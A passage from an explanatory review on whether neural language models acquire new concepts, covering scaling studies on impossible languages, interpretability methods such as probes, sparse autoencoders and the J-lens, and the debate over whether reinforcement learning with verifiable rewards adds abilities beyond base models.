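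Kallini and Potts also note that nothing in a language model defines the point at which it has "learned" a language. Perplexity changes gradually, and the models in these studies trained for at most a few thousand steps. A slower learning curve shows that a language is less *favoured*, but researchers could show that it is not *reachable* only by finding that the curve stops improving however much data and training they add. None of the studies shows this, and the networks that learned the counting rules are direct evidence against a limit.

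### Larger models

The studies so far used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 14 billion weights on variants of BabyLM text. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its control, as a percentage.

| Variant | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
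|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The gaps are much smaller in the largest model than in GPT-2, except for the random shuffle. On fully reversed text, the 3-billion-weight Llama model did slightly better than on the control. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which the reversible variants preserve.

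Prior training is another difference, besides size. The Llama models had already trained on 9 trillion tokens, and the Qwen models on 18 trillion, before Jia and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 10 million words of the altered languages. The experiment therefore tests whether a model that already knows English can adapt to a distorted version of it, which is easier than learning that version from scratch. Participants in the Italian study also already knew at least one language.

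Comparing models from the same family shows the effect of size more clearly. The gap for the shuffle by length was nearly the same in the Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and fell only in the 14-billion-weight model. The gaps for the other two reversible variants in the table shrank more steadily, but they were small to begin with.

The size of the improvement also depends on how it is measured. For the shuffle by length, the extra surprisal fell from 0.66 bits per token in GPT-2 to 0.23 in the largest Qwen model. But surprisal on ordinary English also fell, from 4.5 bits to 1.3, so the extra surprisal rose slightly as a share of it, from about 15% to 17%. For the marker four words after the verb, the extra surprisal fell both in bits and as a share of surprisal on ordinary English, from about 9% to about 1%.

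These results suggest that the preferences of a small model trained on little text may not persist in a large one. They don't show whether size or earlier training weakens those preferences. To separate the two, researchers would have to train large models on impossible languages from random starting weights, which none of these studies did.

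## What inspection of trained networks shows about their concepts

Perplexity and error rates describe a network's outputs, and two networks can produce the same outputs with different concepts, as the two parity networks did. To find out which concepts a trained network has, researchers need to look at its activations. In GPT-2 small, these are 768 unlabeled numbers for every token at every layer. Every method for finding concepts in these numbers assumes that concepts take a particular form, and that assumption partly determines what the method finds.

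### Units and directions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reviews the evidence for the simplest assumption, that each concept has its own unit, and considers it weak. Researchers have found units that switch on for wheels or grass in photographs, and others that follow the sentiment of a text. But such units often respond only weakly to the supposed concept and do not play its role in the network's predictions. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

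Most current methods assume instead that a concept is a direction. A list of n activations is a point in a space with n dimensions, and a direction in that space is a list of n weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products measures how far the point lies along the direction. In the XOR network, neither hidden unit represents XOR, but the direction (1, −1) does, because h₁ − h₂ is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

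A space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can therefore store far more concepts than it has units, with little interference, if only a few are active at a time.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled examples, record its activations h, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent.

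A linear probe is equivalent to the single unit that cannot compute XOR, so it has the same limit. A linear probe for XOR fails on the XOR network's inputs, even though they contain all the information, and succeeds on the hidden layer. A probe with its own hidden layer would succeed on the inputs too, but the probe would then be computing XOR itself, and researchers would wrongly attribute that computation to the network. Researchers often prefer linear probes for this reason, but linear probes miss any concept the network stores in another form.

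*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* uses linear probes to test whether a network has a concept. Its images fall into 18 classes, each combining one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. If a probe for "horizontal" learns from only some of the classes with a horizontal layout but also works on the others, the network probably represents the layout in the same way whatever the shape or edge. The networks passed this test.

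However, someone has to choose the property before training a probe. Probes can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

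- encoder: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers, and f is a list of m feature values, where m is usually much larger than n. The function σ keeps these values non-negative and makes most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up these directions, weighted by f. The first part of the loss is the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. The second part penalises using many features, with weight λ. In the simplest design, σ is a ReLU and S(f) is the sum of the feature values. Some designs add a third term that revives features that never activate.

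Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (2.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three directions. With all offsets at zero, the encoder might work like this:

| Direction | Encoder weights | Weighted sum for x | Feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 2.2 − 1.2 = 1 | 1 |
| B = (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 2 | 2 |
| C = (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2.2 | 0 |

The decoder then computes 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which equals x, so the error is 0. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3, and the total loss is also 0.3.

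Adding a fourth direction, D = (0.81, 0.59), which points the same way as x, lets the decoder rebuild x as about 2.72 × D and lowers the penalty to 0.27. If A stands for "blue" and B for "square", then D stands for "blue square". The loss is lower with D even if the model only uses blue and square separately. Leask and colleagues describe the same problem with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and use two for each object, while a larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and use a single feature per object.

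### Putting features into words

The directions, or features, that a network learns in training do not come with names, so researchers usually collect texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what the texts have in common. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini texts that activated a feature to different degrees and asked for an explanation that fitted the pattern of activation.

A label produced this way describes when a feature is active, not what the model does with it. The label also depends on the labelling model's concepts. If a feature tracks a property that no word describes, the labelling model will probably still produce a description, and a reader may not notice that it only roughly fits. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that matching features to interpretable concepts is still an open problem.

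### Dictionaries of different sizes

If networks had one true set of features, a large enough dictionary should find it, and enlarging the dictionary further would change little. Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders of different sizes on the activations of one layer of GPT-2 small. The table shows five of them. Replacing the layer's activations with zeros damages the model's predictions, and the last column gives the share of that damage avoided by using the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of zeros.

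| Features in the dictionary | Features active per token | Squared error | Share of damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

The largest dictionary has 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its error is 42% of the smallest dictionary's. The last doubling in size removed only about 6% of the remaining error. Some of the activation stays unexplained even with nearly 100,000 features, and the table doesn't show what that part contains.

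The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Earlier work found that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Splitting alone would be harmless, because the small dictionary would be a coarser version of the large one. To test whether larger dictionaries do more than split features, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. An improved reconstruction means the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a worse one probably means the combined dictionary represents the same information twice.

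Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones, predicted fairly well whether adding a feature from the larger dictionary would improve the smaller one. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve it. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the next smaller one. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

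Other features in the larger dictionaries each closely resembled several features from a smaller dictionary, as D resembles both A (0.81) and B (0.96) in the worked example. To break such features down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of the first. It expressed each of 49,152 features as a combination of about four features from a new dictionary of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for the Android operating system into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

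When given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the same model had written all the descriptions, so the result is better evidence that they agree with one another than that they fit GPT-2. The second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation in the first one's directions.

Fodor thought that most concepts with a word of their own are primitive. EINSTEIN is a single feature in one dictionary and a combination of features in another, and there is no more reason to treat one dictionary as GPT-2's own than the other. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They studied only two models and no very large autoencoders, so some other method might still find a single best set of features.

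### Circles, points and lines

An autoencoder's design matters as well as its size. The penalty in the ReLU design pushes feature values below their true values. In the example with A, B and C, the loss is lowest when the values are about 0.97 and 1.97 instead of 1 and 2. Researchers developed other designs partly to avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold and sets any value below it to zero.

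*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that each of these designs can find only concepts with a certain geometry. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary separates activations with a concept from those without it. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and each take up the same number of dimensions. Suppose a network represented one concept by activations near (1, 0) and another by activations near (3, 0). A threshold of 2 on the first coordinate would separate them, but a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 and no offsets would use the same feature for both because they lie in the same direction.

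Some concepts need more than a single line to represent them. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that when GPT-2 processes the names of weekdays, a group of its autoencoder features traces out a circle. A circle fits the week because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, and a straight line can't put the seven days in order while keeping the first and last together. On an ideal circle, neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so moving forward a day means rotating by that angle.

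An autoencoder can rebuild such a circle in more than one way. With four directions pointing right, up, left and down, a day at 51° is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up". With seven directions, each day can have its own. The second dictionary is sparser, but someone who read only its labels would see seven separate features and might never notice the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws this distinction more generally. If concepts are defined as directions, a method recovers a curved shape by finding a group of directions whose combinations contain it, whereas if they are defined as points, it does so by finding landmarks along the shape.

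Sparse autoencoders are still widely used in 2026, and still criticized. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features that seemed to stand for one thing stand for several (hidden polysemanticity) and that different features duplicate one another (redundancy). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method beats random baselines, and cites *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025). These problems mean that a list of features is not an inventory of a model's concepts, though the features may still be useful for prediction or for suggesting hypotheses.

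### Whether different networks learn the same concepts

The choice of method would matter less if networks always learned the same concepts, because researchers could then look for what different networks have in common. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become larger and more capable, they represent data in more similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

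The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason why something like this might happen. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but their individual positions have almost no effect on what happens across the room. A few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. If most of the world is like this, many different learners should find the same summaries useful, whatever they started with.

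If networks develop the same kinds of concepts as people do, that convergence would count against strong nativism. Quine thought people have an innate ability to judge similarity and so can find the world's natural kinds. Freiesleben points out that, given such convergence, people may have developed their concepts by solving prediction problems, without any such innate ability.

There is some evidence that trained networks converge on representations similar to those in hand-designed systems and animal brains. Early layers of trained convolutional networks closely match edge detectors that engineers had designed by hand. A language model that has to break lines at a fixed width represents its position in the line in a way that partly resembles the place cells and boundary cells of mice, although the model has no body.

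Against this, Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues showing that image classifiers also rely on texture patterns that predict the right answer but people do not use. In another case, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

It is also hard to define when two networks' representations are "the same". Suppose one network represents a cat, a dog and a car by the points (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0), and a second network uses the same points rotated by 90°, which gives (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1). The distances between the points are the same in both networks, so a measure that compares distances would find perfect agreement. But a probe that separates animals from cars along the direction (1, 0) works in the first network and fails in the second.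 Two networks could also place the same items close together and still differ in the finer distinctions that their later layers use.

Even if networks really do form similar concepts, that would not prove that the world alone produced the similarity. Most large language models are transformers trained on overlapping collections of human writing, so they share much of their built-in structure as well as their data. Comparing learners with very different architectures and training data would be a stronger test.

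### Concepts a model can put into words

Another approach takes its dictionary from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how much every number in the final layer would change if each number in the current activation changed slightly, and averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts:

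J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues, multiplies an activation by J and then by the table the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. J is averaged over many texts because an activation might promote a word in one text for incidental reasons. Each token gets one direction per layer. The *J-space* is the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually at most 25, can add up to.

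The researchers applied the lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in Opus 4.5.

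The same direction also affects the model's answers in different tasks. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" can change the capital, language and continent that the model gives. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were only weakly active before the swap, especially numbers.

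The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. To test whether this part matters more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues constructed directions for concepts by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had a median of 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the inside part put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part, with both changes scaled to the same size.

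The rest of the activations support other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token over a range of layers. The model could still judge grammar and sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. When they removed the directions over the broadest range of layers, its accuracy on questions that need an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, which fits the theorems about chains of thought.

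A model can use information that never enters the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks them at about the right place, so something in it must track the number of characters. But the lens shows no numbers. When the model is asked how long the line is, numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer. The model has the count in both cases, but the count is available for it to state only in the second. Shea's distinction between concepts and simpler representations may roughly correspond to this difference.

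Variance measures the size of activations, not the number of concepts, and many of the autoencoder features outside the J-space concern syntax and bookkeeping. It therefore doesn't follow that more than 90% of a model's concepts are beyond words. The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. A concept that people have no word for would be especially easy to miss.

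Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments with his students on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He reports in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that the main claims held up. This is evidence that separately trained models develop a similar working memory, but not that they hold the same concepts in it. Nanda does not consider the J-lens canonical and expects it to give many false positives. He thinks sparse autoencoders probably capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones.

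### Showing that a model uses a concept

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. Probes and feature labels provide evidence for only the first condition, so in Shea's terms they can show that the part carries information about the concept, but not that it represents the concept.

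A concept that can be read from a network may affect only some of the tasks in which it appears. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages and, for a Spanish passage, replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, even though replacing the direction had almost no effect on some of them. Anyone who claims that a model uses a concept therefore has to specify what the model uses it for.

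A swap might also succeed even if the model takes no intermediate step. The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", so that replacing it changes the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer itself at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers, which suggests that the model works out the animal before the number of legs. Nanda considers whether a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might similarly combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" in one step, and never represent France as such. He thinks the comparison of depths makes this unlikely for Claude, but on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well.

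In 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the part of an intermediate concept outside the J-space, and the answer still changed 28% of the time. When they held the concept's J-space directions at their original values during the swap, the answer changed 6% of the time. Most of the first swap's effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

Negative results are harder to interpret. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* removed the direction that best separated one simple concept from its alternatives, such as ovals from polygons. If a network used shape to classify the images, its accuracy should have dropped to chance where shape mattered and stayed the same elsewhere. The networks failed the test. But the procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and the experiments removed only the most prominent direction, so the networks may still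 have had access to the concept in another form.

A small change to the XOR network shows how this can happen. If a third hidden unit, h₃, also computes AND, and the output is 1 when h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − 0.5 > 0, the network still computes XOR. Setting h₂ or h₃ alone to zero changes none of its four outputs, but setting both to zero turns XOR into OR. A researcher who removed the units one at a time would conclude that the network does not use AND.

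## Whether later training or context adds concepts a model lacked

Researchers can test directly whether a model has gained anything by comparing it with an earlier version of itself. The earlier version is usually a *base model*, a language model that has learned to predict text (pretraining) but has had no further training. Everything in the base model counts as built in relative to what comes later.

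Much of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it learns only from its own attempts. This training greatly improves scores, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not or only solves the same problems more reliably.

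### Counting successes with pass@k

A language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it calculates, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The standard measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02, pass@1 is 2%, pass@64 is about 73% and pass@256 is about 99%.

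Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one in 50% of samples and the hard one in 2%. After reinforcement learning, these rates are 95% and 0.01%. The average scores are:

| | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.0% | 86.3% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt and much worse with 64. In this example, training made the model more reliable on the easy problem but nearly eliminated its rare successes on the hard one.

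Researchers estimate pass@k from a limited number of samples by calculating the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for pass@2 is 50%.

### What "outside the base model's range" means

A language model converts its scores for the next token into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so every string has a nonzero probability, including a correct proof of a theorem the model has never seen. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes this about the starting model. But if a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1/10, the whole solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too low for the model to ever write it in practice.

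Researchers therefore choose a number of samples, often between 64 and 1,024, and treat a problem as outside the model's range if no sample solves it. The number is arbitrary, and failure across only a few samples is weak evidence. If all 256 samples fail, the success rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. The limit is 4.6% for 64 samples and 31% for eight.

A large budget has a different weakness, because the model may guess the right answer by chance. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 256 times gives a 23% chance of hitting the right one. Many evaluations also discard the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some strings a probability of zero, but only because of how the researchers draw the samples.

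### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that models trained with reinforcement learning lost their advantage over their base models when both were allowed many attempts at each problem, and that the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training continued. After analysing the solutions, they concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did introduce new patterns of reasoning.

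Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion the same year with ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for writing program specifications, they reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve, most of all where the starting model is weak.

There is a simple theoretical reason to expect Yue and colleagues' result. A common training objective, which *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* also uses, is

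J = E[r] − γ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r] is the average reward, with r = 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The model in training is π, the starting model is π_ref, and the KL term measures how far apart their probabilities are. The best possible π multiplies the starting probability of every correct response by e^(1/γ), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If γ is 0.2, the factor is about 148. A problem that the base model solves in 2% of samples then comes out right about 75% of the time, but one that it solves once in a billion samples still comes out right only about once in 7 million.

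*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a related model, in which training changes only the probabilities of solution strategies that the base model already has and shares across problems. Favouring a strategy that works on most problems makes the others less likely, so the trained model may fail on problems that need a rare strategy. Because the paper assumes that training can't add strategies, it can't establish that real training is limited in this way. In a real network, success on one problem changes weights that affect all the other problems, and it can raise the chance of solving a slightly harder problem enough for the next round of training to work.

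### Training at the edge of competence

Nobody knows exactly what text most large models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by generating all the training text themselves. They trained small transformers with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem presented a chain of arithmetic operations as a story, for example about animals in a zoo.

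Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if all the steps were correct too, which ruled out lucky guesses.

On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11–14 operations did raise pass@128 on problems with more than 10 operations, even those with 15–20, which the base model almost never solved. The researchers call 11–14 operations the model's "edge of competence", because the base model usually fails on these problems but sometimes solves them. Easier problems leave it little to learn, and on much harder ones it produces too few correct solutions to reinforce.

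Zhang, Neubig and Yue think differences in pretraining coverage explain the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while several studies that found real gains used artificial tasks with little pretraining coverage.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used one story setting. This setting appeared only in problems with two operations, while another appeared in problems with up to 20. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the first setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting. When it had made up 1%, the model succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

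Reinforcement learning could extend short chains into long ones, but it could not supply the basic elements of an unfamiliar setting. This resembles Fodor's 1975 distinction between complex and primitive concepts. The network could still learn the missing elements from a small amount of ordinary pretraining. Reinforcement learning failed to add them because it works by reinforcing successful attempts, and the model had none.

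### Larger models and other tasks

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released models, with up to 32 billion weights, with the models they were trained from. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, so they were not plain base models. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing an answer before reaching the token limit, getting finished answers right more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model could not, which Yang calls "reach".

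When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of this gap when given more tokens. When the starting models already had enough tokens, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang measured reach by counting the problems on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, then subtracting the reverse cases. Because eight failures are weak evidence of inability, he also checked individual physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting models solved 87 of the first 121 when given 56 more attempts. In another 22 cases the difference disappeared when both models answered again, and in nine it concerned only the form of the answer. That left three gains, and checking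 23 more problems added two, so only five of the 144 apparent gains held up.

Yang's definition of reach excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it ran out of tokens in at least one attempt. Counting these as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a later version of Liu and colleagues' model. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the trained models got right. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five confirmed gains. These results modestly support the claim that very long training can add something.

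*AuXSpec* gives a clearer counterexample. Its models write formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must do. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 samples, while its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model had already solved 88.2% within eight samples. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

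This starting model had already learned from examples of the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improves a base model. The gap also narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. But the result does show that the starting model doesn't always catch up within a few hundred samples. It also fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's explanation if formal specifications are rare in ordinary text.

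### How few tokens account for the gain

Reinforcement learning may change a model's behaviour at only a few points in a solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 AIME problems and Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They built a hybrid that compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's at every position. It used the trained model's token where the two differed and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

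| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 samples, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, but it recovered about 90% of the gain in pass@1 and solved more problems than the trained model at 256 samples. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates the value of what it learned, possibly because its solutions had become less varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that the hybrid's results don't prove that training created reasoning the base model could never produce.

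They also tested whether reinforcement learning merely exaggerates the base model's preferences. Power sampling does this without training. It raises each whole response's probability to a power, here 4, and rescales the results. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2 and a single wrong one has 0.8, power sampling lowers the right answer's probability to about 0.004. Reinforcement learning can raise it, because the checker identifies the right answer. On AIME, power sampling was no better overall than always taking the most likely next token. So even if reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning, it gives the model information about which of its possible solutions work.

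Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in Olmo-3-7B. When they made its answers begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

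The word "Okay" has this effect because of the model's training data. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and repeated the training. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. In other contexts, the retrained model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food. Later training gave a familiar word a new role, but that role was to start a kind of reasoning the model could also start in other ways.

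Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, so these results don't apply to every model. They studied reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and they acknowledge that longer training with several stages may add abilities that no opening could bring out.

### Tracking features through training

None of these scores shows whether a model has formed new internal features. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model with 1.5 billion weights at 13 points during training on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13 versions. They then kept its dictionary of 12,288 features fixed and measured how the average strength of each feature changed:

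Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0),

where ā_f(0) is the average activation of feature f at the start and ā_f(T) is its average at the end.

Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The strengthened features mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. Features for the objects and units in the problems became weaker.

The reward required the model to put its answer inside a special marker, and much of the early improvement came from learning this format. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations raised its accuracy under this rule from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. When the researchers ignored formatting, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%. But 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy measured without the formatting rule from 30.0%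 to 40.8%, so longer training improved the answers as well as their format.

Du and colleagues also selected 29 school-level word problems that a base model got wrong when it always took the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Training had therefore made existing successes more likely. But 23.5% of the base model's individual samples on these problems were correct, so the test had little chance of finding a new ability. It doesn't show what happens on problems that a base model almost never solves.

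A fixed dictionary can also miss a new feature. Suppose activations consist of three numbers and every direction in the dictionary has 0 as its third number. If training creates a feature in the direction (0, 0, 1), none of the measured feature values will change, and the new feature will appear only as reconstruction error.

Du and colleagues reduced this risk by including activations from the trained versions when they built the dictionary. But the dictionary left 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end. They also built it from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its solution, so it could lack features that arise only during the solution. They describe an artificial benchmark for detecting new features but report no results from it.

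Researchers can also compare dictionaries from before and after training. Du and colleagues consider one such method, SAE-Track, poorly suited to finding new features because it updates the autoencoder from one version of the model to the next, so each dictionary inherits the previous one. They also mention crosscoders, which learn one set of features for two models and give each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature that has a substantial direction only in the later model might be new. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how many such differences arise by chance, since autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn different features.

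### New structure from context alone

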